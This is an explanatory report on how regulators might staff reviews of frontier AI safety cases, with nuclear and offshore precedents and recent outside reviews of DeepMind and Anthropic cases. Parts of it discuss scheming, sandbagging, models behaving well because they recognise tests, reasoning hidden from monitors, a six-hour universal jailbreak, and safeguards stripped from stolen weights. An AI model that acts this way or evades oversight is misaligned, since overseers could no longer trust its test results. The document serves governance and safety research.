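# How regulators organise teams to review AI developers' safety cases

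## What does a review team decide about a safety case?

A safety case is a company's structured argument, backed by evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore oil platforms, often because a regulator will not let them operate otherwise. Since 2024, AI developers and government institutes have applied the idea to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Someone other than the author must then judge whether the argument is sound. A regulator can give that job to one specialist office, to staff borrowed from several offices, or to a panel, and the arrangement may affect which mistakes the reviewers catch.

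Safety cases began formally in British nuclear regulation in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) ties their growth to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. In the older style of regulation, a company mostly showed that its design followed the rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports that accidents discredited this approach, because a firm could follow the rules without thoroughly examining whether its own system was safe. A safety case lets the company choose its methods, but the reader presumes the system is unsafe until the company has argued convincingly that it is safe.

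### Claims, evidence and reasons for doubt

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough". In their sketch, a risk becomes unacceptable when the chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people reaches one in ten million per year. The scope lists the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model, with which safeguards, and for how long.

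The argument in a safety case is made up of claims, which are statements about the system or its surroundings that could turn out false. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how claims fit together, using the example of a model that supposedly lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. The models they had in mind were much weaker than today's, but the structure still applies. Their top claim, that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, is too broad to test. So they break it down by attacker, method and target, and then into tasks that a tester can set, such as capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking skill on practice systems. The test scores form the lowest level of the argument.

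Two kinds of step connect the layers of a safety case. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, and it depends on a side claim that the parts cover everything. Substitution replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. For example, a developer might argue that a model is bad at finding real vulnerabilities because it fails a set of exercises. That argument depends on a side claim that the exercises resemble real attacks. A reviewer who checks only the test results will miss both side claims.

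A defeater is a specific reason why a claim in a safety case may be false or unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sorts defeaters by what they challenge. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim. An undermining defeater discredits the evidence for the claim, for instance by showing that the testers recorded a model's test scores wrongly. An undercutting defeater challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, the scores may be accurate but low because the testers gave the model poor tools.

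In its published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm under ordinary oversight. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without anyone hiding anything. The outage undermines that step in the argument for Gemini's safety, but it does not show that Gemini is dangerous.

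A review team makes several decisions before anyone approves or rejects a safety case. Buhl and colleagues propose that reviewers judge whether the lower-level claims, if true, establish the objective, whether the evidence supports those claims, and whether the scope rests on reasonable assumptions. Reviewers should also repeat some of the developer's tests. Faults in the structure can be hard to spot, even for experts. Feakins and colleagues point out that in the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is linked directly to evidence, with no argument to explain why that evidence is enough.

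A safety case always leaves some doubt. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, the company or person who owns the risk decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. A licensing regulator also decides whether to permit the activity with that risk. It can approve or refuse, ask for missing evidence, or license a narrower use than the developer wanted.

### Who writes, who reviews, who decides

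Usually the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on the result. The reviewer and the decision-maker can be the same body. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals, the regulator must approve the case before it licenses a company to build or operate. A company that holds or seeks such a licence is called the licensee, and an AI developer would be one if the law required a licence. The reviewer could also be a private auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside experts use secure access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. Few AI safety cases have had any outside review so far.

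When one person reviews a safety case and another decides on it, the reviewer has to pass on their understanding to the decision-maker. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case is weaker evidence than it used to be that its writers understood the system, because haste and AI-written documents mean a text can look coherent without anyone having thought it through. They propose that the decision-maker write down what they understand, what they do not, and whether the gap matters, and be tested on their ability to explain the case and answer challenges to it. They worked through the method on two scenarios and found it usable on paper, but they have not yet tried the tests on an actual decision-maker.

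### Why the reviewer starts at a disadvantage

A reviewer knows less about an AI system than the developer that built it. Buhl and colleagues observe that AI expertise sits mostly in the companies and that developers learn about their models before anyone else. Some of what their staff know is hard to convey even under a legal duty to share information. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's case repeatedly found details missing. They could not tell from the published paper whether the "model" included the tools, memory and guardrails around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The paper did not define "severe harm" either, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. A regulator with legal powers could demand such details, but it would still need staff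 who noticed that they were missing.

The developer also wants its safety case accepted, and it has competitors. Even an honest writer who sets out to show that a system is safe is highly prone to confirmation bias, which Hawkins describes as looking for evidence that supports a conclusion already reached and tending to ignore the rest. His main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful one would have saved the aircraft. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, safety-case researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) count this bias among the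 credible objections to safety cases. A partial remedy is to have reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's case did.

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had seen much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* called this a bold statement. The comparison alone is weak evidence against safety cases, because regulators tend to require them where the work is already dangerous. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They are more confident, based on the experience of older industries, that a safety case is worth little without a capable body to review it.

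### Two kinds of error

A review team makes a false acceptance when it approves a safety case for a system that is not safe enough, and a false rejection when it refuses or delays a safety case for one that is. Delay counts because a model that waits a year for its licence may be obsolete by the time the licence arrives.

Both definitions depend on whether the system is safe, but reviewers mostly see a document, and a safe system can have an unsound safety case. If a team rejects a seriously flawed case for a system that is in fact safe, it has made a false rejection, even though it read the document correctly. Buhl and colleagues allow that a developer might have good grounds for confidence in a system and be unable to put them into an adequate safety case, but they find this hard to imagine in practice. A safe system with a badly written case is much easier to imagine. A team can also approve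 a weak case and be right only because the system happens to be safe.

A regulator that demands stronger proof will make fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. Better information can reduce both, and the rule for combining several reviewers' verdicts also affects the balance between them. Regulators have difficulty learning from their record because false rejections are harder to detect than false acceptances. A false acceptance may lead to an accident and a public inquiry, but after a false rejection the system never runs, so nobody finds out that it would have been safe. The developer's claim that it was safe doesn't help, because the developer would say so either way.

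### Ways of organising the reviewers

Regulators organise review teams in four recurring ways, which differ in who reads each part of the case, who combines the findings, who challenges them, and who decides. The table gives a typical version of each.

| Form | Who reads what | Who joins the findings | Who challenges them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist unit: one standing office | The unit's own staff read the whole case | A lead reviewer in the unit | Colleagues in the unit, or outsiders it invites | The head of the unit or of the regulator |
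| Matrixed review: separate technical branches | Each branch reads its own part | A coordinator, who may have no authority over the branches | Managers within each branch | A senior official above the branches |
| Core team: a small mixed group on one application from start to finish | Members divide the detail and share the whole | The team's lead | Members from other disciplines | A senior official, on the lead's advice |
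| Cross-office panel: members from several offices or agencies | Members read the case or a staff summary, then discuss it | The chair, or a vote | Members from other offices | The panel, or the official it advises |

A lead reviewer is accountable for combining the specialists' findings into one judgement on the whole case. Any of the four forms can have one. Regulators can also combine forms, for example by having a core team write the assessment and a panel question it. Comparing forms by name can therefore mislead, because a panel may perform well due to the work of staff who read the file before it met.

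### An invented licence application

A hypothetical developer wants a licence to offer a new model to customers over the internet. It claims that the model, offered this way, gives no serious help to people who attack computer networks. Its safety case has three parts.

The first part covers measured capability. The developer tested the model with its safeguards switched off, and reports that the model adds little on most attack tasks but would help noticeably with a few. The review team needs people who run model evaluations to judge whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, and working security experts to judge how closely a practice exercise resembles a real intrusion.

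The second part covers safeguards against misuse on the few tasks where the model would help. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also assumes a model too capable for its developer to argue that it could do no harm. The safeguards in its example include training the model to refuse, automatic filters on requests and answers, and account bans. Hired testers try to get round them, and the developer estimates whether the effort required would put real attackers off. A reviewer needs experience of breaking such safeguards, and some knowledge of who the likely attackers are and how much trouble they would take.

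The third part covers the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer. Reviewing this part requires expertise in protecting secrets. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists hardware, software, personnel and facilities among the things a developer would have to strengthen. Few people are expert in all three parts, so a regulator will be tempted to assign them to different reviewers.

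The parts of a safety case depend on each other, however. The outline by Clymer and colleagues requires a separate claim that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the model is in use. Theft of the model's weights would make that claim false. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), many safeguards are built into the weights, and a thief could remove them with relatively little further training and pass the stripped model on to others.

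Suppose the security reviewer reports that the weights are safe from criminal gangs, though perhaps not from a foreign intelligence service, and considers that good by industry standards. The safeguards reviewer reports that the filters hold against a novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Both reports are correct, but "attacker" means a state in one and an amateur in the other. Neither reviewer has considered that a state might steal the model and an amateur might later download a copy with the safeguards removed. That amateur would get the help described in the first part of the case. How much this matters depends on how large that help is, which the capability reviewer knows, and on how likely the theft is, which nobody knows well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of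 model weights as of December 2025, but a company whose weights were stolen might not know or might not disclose it.

A similar gap can occur between the first two parts. The hired testers attack the safeguards with a list of harmful requests, which the developer draws up from the tasks on which the model proved helpful. If the capability tests missed a task, the list will omit it too, yet both parts will look complete. Goemans and colleagues guard against such omissions by stating as a separate claim that the breakdown of risks is adequate. The invented application has no heading for that claim, so a regulator that divides the case among reviewers by its three headings will assign no one to check it.

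## Who reviews AI developers' safety cases today?

The European Union, California and New York all have laws on frontier AI, but none of them requires a developer to get a safety case approved before it releases a model. Their officials have therefore never had to divide up the review of an application like the invented one. Outsiders have reviewed a few safety cases and similar documents, usually at the developer's invitation, and some recorded how much work it took.

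### Public bodies and their powers

The European Commission has the widest legal powers. Under the EU AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the severe risks those models create. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office. The office can demand documents and test a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the office and can send it a formal alert about a model. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it put AI safety in one unit and regulatory compliance in another, so the staff who judge whether a company broke the law may not be the ones who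 understand its model's dangers.

A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Signatories must send the AI Office a safety framework, a company's policy for finding and limiting severe risks. The Code also calls for a report justifying each new model's release. This report resembles a safety case, but the developer does not have to wait for the office to approve it before releasing the model.

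California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks. A developer that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. Developers must disclose how they use outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI applies the framework to its released models. It applies the framework to models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk is that a model gets around the company's oversight.

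The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has technical staff but no legal power over developers. It tests models that companies agree to share. When it tested the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the institute could not properly check the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A regulator with the power to withhold a licence could have insisted on that check.

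The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also depends on voluntary agreements. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards and does not regulate companies. In November 2024 the Center's predecessor launched TRAINS, a taskforce that tests models for national security risks, with members from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. TRAINS is the nearest American equivalent of a cross-office panel for frontier AI, but it does not approve or refuse models.

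Much of this outside work is testing, which is narrower than reviewing a safety case. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of the company's models that confirm or add to the evidence for its safety claims. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, says it is very hard to know whether such results mean much outside the settings tested. A safety case needs a side claim that the results apply outside those settings, and a tester contracted only to run the test has no reason to examine that claim.

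Developers also promise little independent internal review. Stelling and colleagues scored the published frameworks of twelve developers, and seven got zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having an executive risk officer was also zero. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may do more than it has promised.

### Six people and one published argument

DeepMind's safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a rare example of one that outsiders have reviewed in full. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They came from City St George's, University of London; the nonprofit SaferAI; and the AI Governance Taskforce run by Arcadia Impact. Between them they had expertise in system safety, AI governance,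 machine learning and model evaluation, though some had not worked on safety cases before.

The reviewers worked as a core team and began by studying safety cases and Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging them. Each member then read DeepMind's paper independently and wrote down their doubts. The reviewers recommend that other teams have their lead sort these first doubts and give each member tasks that match their background.

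After the solo reading, the team examined what the safety case covered and which decision it was meant to support, and checked its logic. They drew up a model of the system because DeepMind had not published one. They brainstormed ways the AI model could cause severe harm and worked out four of them in detail. Some members weighed the test evidence while others searched the literature for counterexamples. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the safety case fails.

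For the logic check, two members each examined one branch of DeepMind's argument and then criticised each other's work, so each branch had two readers.

The reviewers recommend that people assess a question individually before discussing it as a group, to avoid group-think, because someone who has heard a colleague's answer is less likely to find a different one. They apply this to identifying routes to harm, judging how serious the risk is and weighing the evidence. They also recommend that reviewers form a view before seeing the developer's. Taken together, the doubts from the team's first solo readings included many of the points that the structured review later developed, and a few that it never reached, such as DeepMind's assumption that a model either can scheme or cannot, with nothing in between. But the team did not run a second group that talked first, so it can't tell how much the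 rule contributed.

DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and stealth at the level of the best humans to do severe harm. DeepMind also argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

To challenge the first branch, the reviewers added Knight Capital to the CrowdStrike outage as an example. In August 2012, a faulty software update at this trading firm sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million, with no stealth involved. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, which weakens the example. The CrowdStrike outage exceeds the threshold, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone.

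On the second branch, the reviewers found that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the more important claim that the model lacked the ability in actual use. DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and had said little about how human oversight worked in practice, although its argument relied on that oversight. The reviewers also argued that tests of a model are not enough without evidence about the organisation that runs it, which aviation and nuclear regulators expect.

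The team had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before the project began and had the chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers therefore spent time building things they would otherwise have requested, including the system model and the analysis of possible harms. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going on. A regulator could do that, which would save some of the four person-months. But those four person-months covered only one round of review. A licence application would normally go through several, and in this case it would also have included internal evidence for the reviewers to read.

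The reviewers also caution that they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and that they judged it by the stricter standard that a deployment decision calls for. They attribute the gaps to the state of the field more than to DeepMind. The two people who formally weighed the evidence learned a good deal from the exercise, but its results were not directly useful. The team also assessed the value of its own review, so someone else needs to check its favourable verdict on outside review.

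### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports with far more access. A risk report is Anthropic's argument that a model poses little danger of a stated kind, and it serves much the same purpose as a safety case. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe.

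A small METR team received a draft of Anthropic's report on 20 August 2025 and finished its review on 28 October. The team saw the unredacted report and a critical review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and it could question staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistency.

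METR's most useful result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Anthropic's argument relied partly on reading that reasoning, and a model under such pressure may learn to keep bad intentions out of it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic rechecked, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Someone reading only the published document could not have caught this. However, METR had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing had gone into training.

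METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. There were fewer because Anthropic had since rewritten the report or answered the objections.

The next review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), was faster. It took three weeks, from 11 February to 4 March, and covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers exposed faults in the evidence: a scan of training environments for bad incentives had failed on 4% of them, and a set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems. METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but disagreed with the argument on two major points: the model might have behaved well in tests because it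 recognised them as tests, and Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities beyond a survey of 16 employees.

That survey was also the main evidence in another part of Anthropic's reporting, on whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development (R&D). METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in the survey. The lowest risk that employees could choose for the key question was "under 50%" within three months, so estimates of 1% and 45% would have been recorded as the same answer. Five of the 16 employees first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

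The table sets these three reviews beside the review of DeepMind's case.

| Case reviewed | Reviewers | Dates or duration | Access | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, scheming (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Six people, about four person-months | Three months | Published papers, one clarification, comments invited on a draft | Important gaps in the case |
| Anthropic, sabotage (Opus 4 and 4.1) | Small team | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal review, checklist, calls, one staff interview | Agrees that risk is low; three significant issues remain |
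| Anthropic, sabotage (Opus 4.6) | Small team | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Agrees that risk is very low; two major disagreements |
| Anthropic, automated R&D (Opus 4.6) | Small team | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | Confidential supplement, shared chat channel | Agrees with the conclusion; finds the evidence inadequate |

METR gives calendar dates and not hours worked, so its effort can't be compared directly with the four person-months.

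In the R&D review, METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the fact that Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. With the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The deciding evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. If a licence to release it had depended on the report, a careful reviewer would have refused the licence, which would have been a mistake if METR is right about the model.

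The R&D review also shows the limits of a single specialist group. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early sign of automation in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. It did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. A regulator would have to find other people to investigate Anthropic's assumption and review those sections, and someone to connect their findings to METR's.

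METR worked under non-disclosure agreements, and in 2026 Anthropic could veto publication of both reviews but did not. METR rephrased one minor point in the sabotage review to protect confidential information, and has said it wants future agreements without a general veto. METR (2026) disclosed that its June post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff.

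METR has also tried writing its own risk assessment instead of critiquing a developer's. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. This approach lets the reviewer look beyond the headings the developer chose, but it takes more work.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, can now demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. It had not asked for one, according to The Next Web's article on the August 2026 report, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

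### Evaluators inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, developers began offering to let outside reviewers work inside their companies. These embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months and see internal material that an ordinary tester would not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged on 12 September to admit such evaluators with access close to an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, executives of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord. NPR reports that the accord commits them to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but that the commitment is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October it was still undecided who pays the evaluators, what they may see and whom they report to.

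The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which it will pay directly. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff were working inside the company as independent evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes their terms. They have company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. They do not see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or, generally, the architecture of the models. Anthropic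 gave up the veto it had held in the spring. It can still require cuts in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly if it considers a cut excessive. METR is the only evaluator on these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers of evaluators, who see less. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish.

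Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike bank examiners, who have legal powers, METR is there by agreement. Months of daily contact may also affect an evaluator's judgement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. He cites experience of security audits rather than figures, but his worry is plausible because the DeepMind review took six part-time reviewers three months, for a case built on published papers.

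OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator thezvi sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcoming the choice of evaluators but arguing that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. The evaluators can talk only to certain people and have no access to the company's internal chat. None of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

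Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October make a similar complaint. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors bargain with the company over small improvements in access. OpenAI says it dismissed the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, OpenAI's remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

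OpenAI says the new assessments complement its own safety cases, and it is focusing the first ones on models in training and internal use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, comes closest to reviewing such a case. It will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, or 24 person-months if they work full time, to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but cannot ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

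Transluce, a nonprofit, will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Of the four organisations' terms, as thezvi quotes them, only Transluce's mention safety case documentation. Its first engagement lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In a second engagement, of about eight weeks in early 2027, it should see how test results feed into decisions to release a model. Each of the four organisations examines part of the problem, and none is responsible for judging a whole safety case.

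## How do regulators that already require safety cases staff a review?

For each application, nuclear and offshore regulators name one official to combine the specialists' findings into a view of the whole case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does much the same for new medicines. The titles and powers of these lead reviewers vary by regulator. The regulators' manuals describe the job in detail but contain much less about how well the arrangement works.

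### Britain's nuclear inspectors

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. It controls large projects through hold points, stages that a licensee may not pass until ONR agrees. A hold point can come before construction, even though nothing on the site is radioactive yet, because a company that has already built something can argue that changing it would cost too much.

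ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) puts a lead inspector in charge of each application. The inspector meets the licensee before it applies, learns the main hazards and chooses which specialists to consult. That choice depends partly on the size of the hazard, the novelty of the proposal, how much the proposal relies on people acting correctly, and the licensee's record. When little is at stake, the lead inspector can take the case for information only and let the licensee proceed.

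In early meetings, the licensee may mistake discussion for approval, or ONR may lose some of its independence. ONR therefore expects the licensee's own safety committee to consider the case first. If inspectors accept a draft to save time, they read it but give no formal feedback until the final version arrives. METR's questions, by contrast, led Anthropic to revise its sabotage report during the review.

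Specialist inspectors then assess the case, each in their own discipline, and they rarely read all of it. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, ONR's guide for these inspectors (Dallas, 2022), tells them to look broadly at the top-level claims and then concentrate on whatever is most significant, novel or uncertain. One technique is the "deep thin slice", in which the inspector picks a narrow matter and follows it through several layers of references down to the data. For example, an inspector might trace the claim that one emergency pump will start to the pump's test records. If an inspector finds a weakness in one place, Dallas expects there to be others elsewhere. The guide advises inspectors who are short of time to take fewer samples and examine each one just as deeply.

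A sample is more likely to catch a widespread fault than an isolated one. Suppose a safety case has 40 parts and an inspector examines four of them at random. The chance of examining at least one faulty part is about 70% if ten parts share the same weakness, but only 10% if a single part is faulty. Inspectors should do better because they aim at the riskiest parts, but they can still miss an isolated fault in a part that looks routine. Attackers look for isolated faults in an AI model's safeguards, so a reviewer of an AI safety case has less reason to trust a sample than a nuclear inspector does.

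ONR's inspectors work out what they expect a safety case to contain before they read much of it. Dallas considers this the best way to notice omissions, which are often the most serious faults and which a reader who simply follows the text will miss. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommended a similar approach.

Dallas also warns that at the boundaries between disciplines, two specialists may each assume the other is covering a point. Inspectors are supposed to agree at the start who will handle each boundary, which helps with the boundaries they foresee. In the invented licence application, the security and safeguards reviewers could have agreed on a sensible division of work and still not noticed that they meant different people by "attacker".

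Outside contractors may contribute technical work, but only inspectors may make regulatory judgements. An inspector normally records the judgement in an assessment report and rates the submission green, amber or red. Green leads to a recommendation to grant permission. Amber means ONR should consider withholding permission, and red means it should withhold permission. The rating applies to the case as the licensee formally submitted it, so the licensee gets no credit for improvements that ONR had to ask for.

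The lead inspector uses the specialists' advice to write a project assessment report, which sets out the proposed decision and the reasons for it. A more senior official, usually a superintending inspector or delivery lead, accepts or rejects the report. ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) requires internal challenge in proportion to the decision's importance.

ONR adds a step for exceptional decisions, such as one that temporarily raises risk in order to lower it later. The decision-maker sends the unsigned report to at least two consultees, typically another superintending inspector and an independent inspector. They have about five working days to say in writing whether they support the decision, and they may not confer until all have replied. They must all agree before the decision goes ahead. If they can't, the division director may convene a panel. The consultees work from the report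 and do not reassess the case, so they will probably miss any error that the specialists missed.

ONR typically tells licensees to allow three months for permission on a single request. A new reactor takes far longer. For example, ONR's assessment of the UK HPR1000 design ran from 2017 to 2022. The guides give no standard team size, and no evidence on how often inspectors miss a serious fault or whether sampling works as well as Dallas believes. The UK government's *Office for Nuclear Regulation post implementation review 2022* (2022) considers the broader question of how effective and efficient ONR is as a body.

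### Topic specialists in the North Sea

Britain's offshore regulator divides the review of each safety case by topic and sets a date for every step. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people, recommended in 1990 that every offshore installation have a safety case. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, now accepts or refuses these cases jointly with a government environmental regulator. Their partnership is called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (HSE, *Safety Cases*).

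Topic assessors read the safety case in detail. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* lists 16 templates for them, on subjects including process engineering, pipelines, diving and human factors. The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021) shows four kinds of manager above them. A topic assessment manager is responsible for the quality of the work in one discipline. The assessment manager coordinates the topics and writes the recommendation on the whole case. A case manager approves that recommendation, and a decision-maker accepts or refuses the case.

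For an installation that produces oil or gas, the assessment manager makes an initial review by day 15 and can return a case that has little chance of being accepted. The topic assessors then have until day 170 to read the case, raise issues and judge the licensee's answers. The recommendation is due by day 175 and the decision by day 180. For other installations, such as mobile drilling rigs, and for major changes to an existing installation, the limit is 90 days.

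The assessment manager also writes instructions that set what each assessor will examine. Assessors can object to the instructions at the start but must then follow them. They need not re-examine information that the regulator has already accepted, which saves a lot of work on a platform that changes slowly. Skipping this re-examination would be riskier for an AI model, because more training or a new tool can make earlier test results irrelevant.

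HSE asks licensees to fill in the initial review template and encourages them to complete the topic templates too. HSE reports that this speeds up assessment and improves the submissions. The practice may also lead assessors to start from the licensee's account of what matters, which ONR tries to avoid by having inspectors set their expectations first.

The Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2023) sets out an escalation process for when one discipline finds a case unacceptable but all the others would accept it, rather than letting the majority decide. Those involved write down their views, circulate them and then meet. If they still disagree, the case manager reviews the issue. If that does not resolve it, an operations manager from outside the case appoints a panel with at least a team leader and a suitable specialist, both sufficiently independent of the case, and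 then makes the formal decision. The process should take about 16 days, and the regulator expects it to finish in time for the recommendation.

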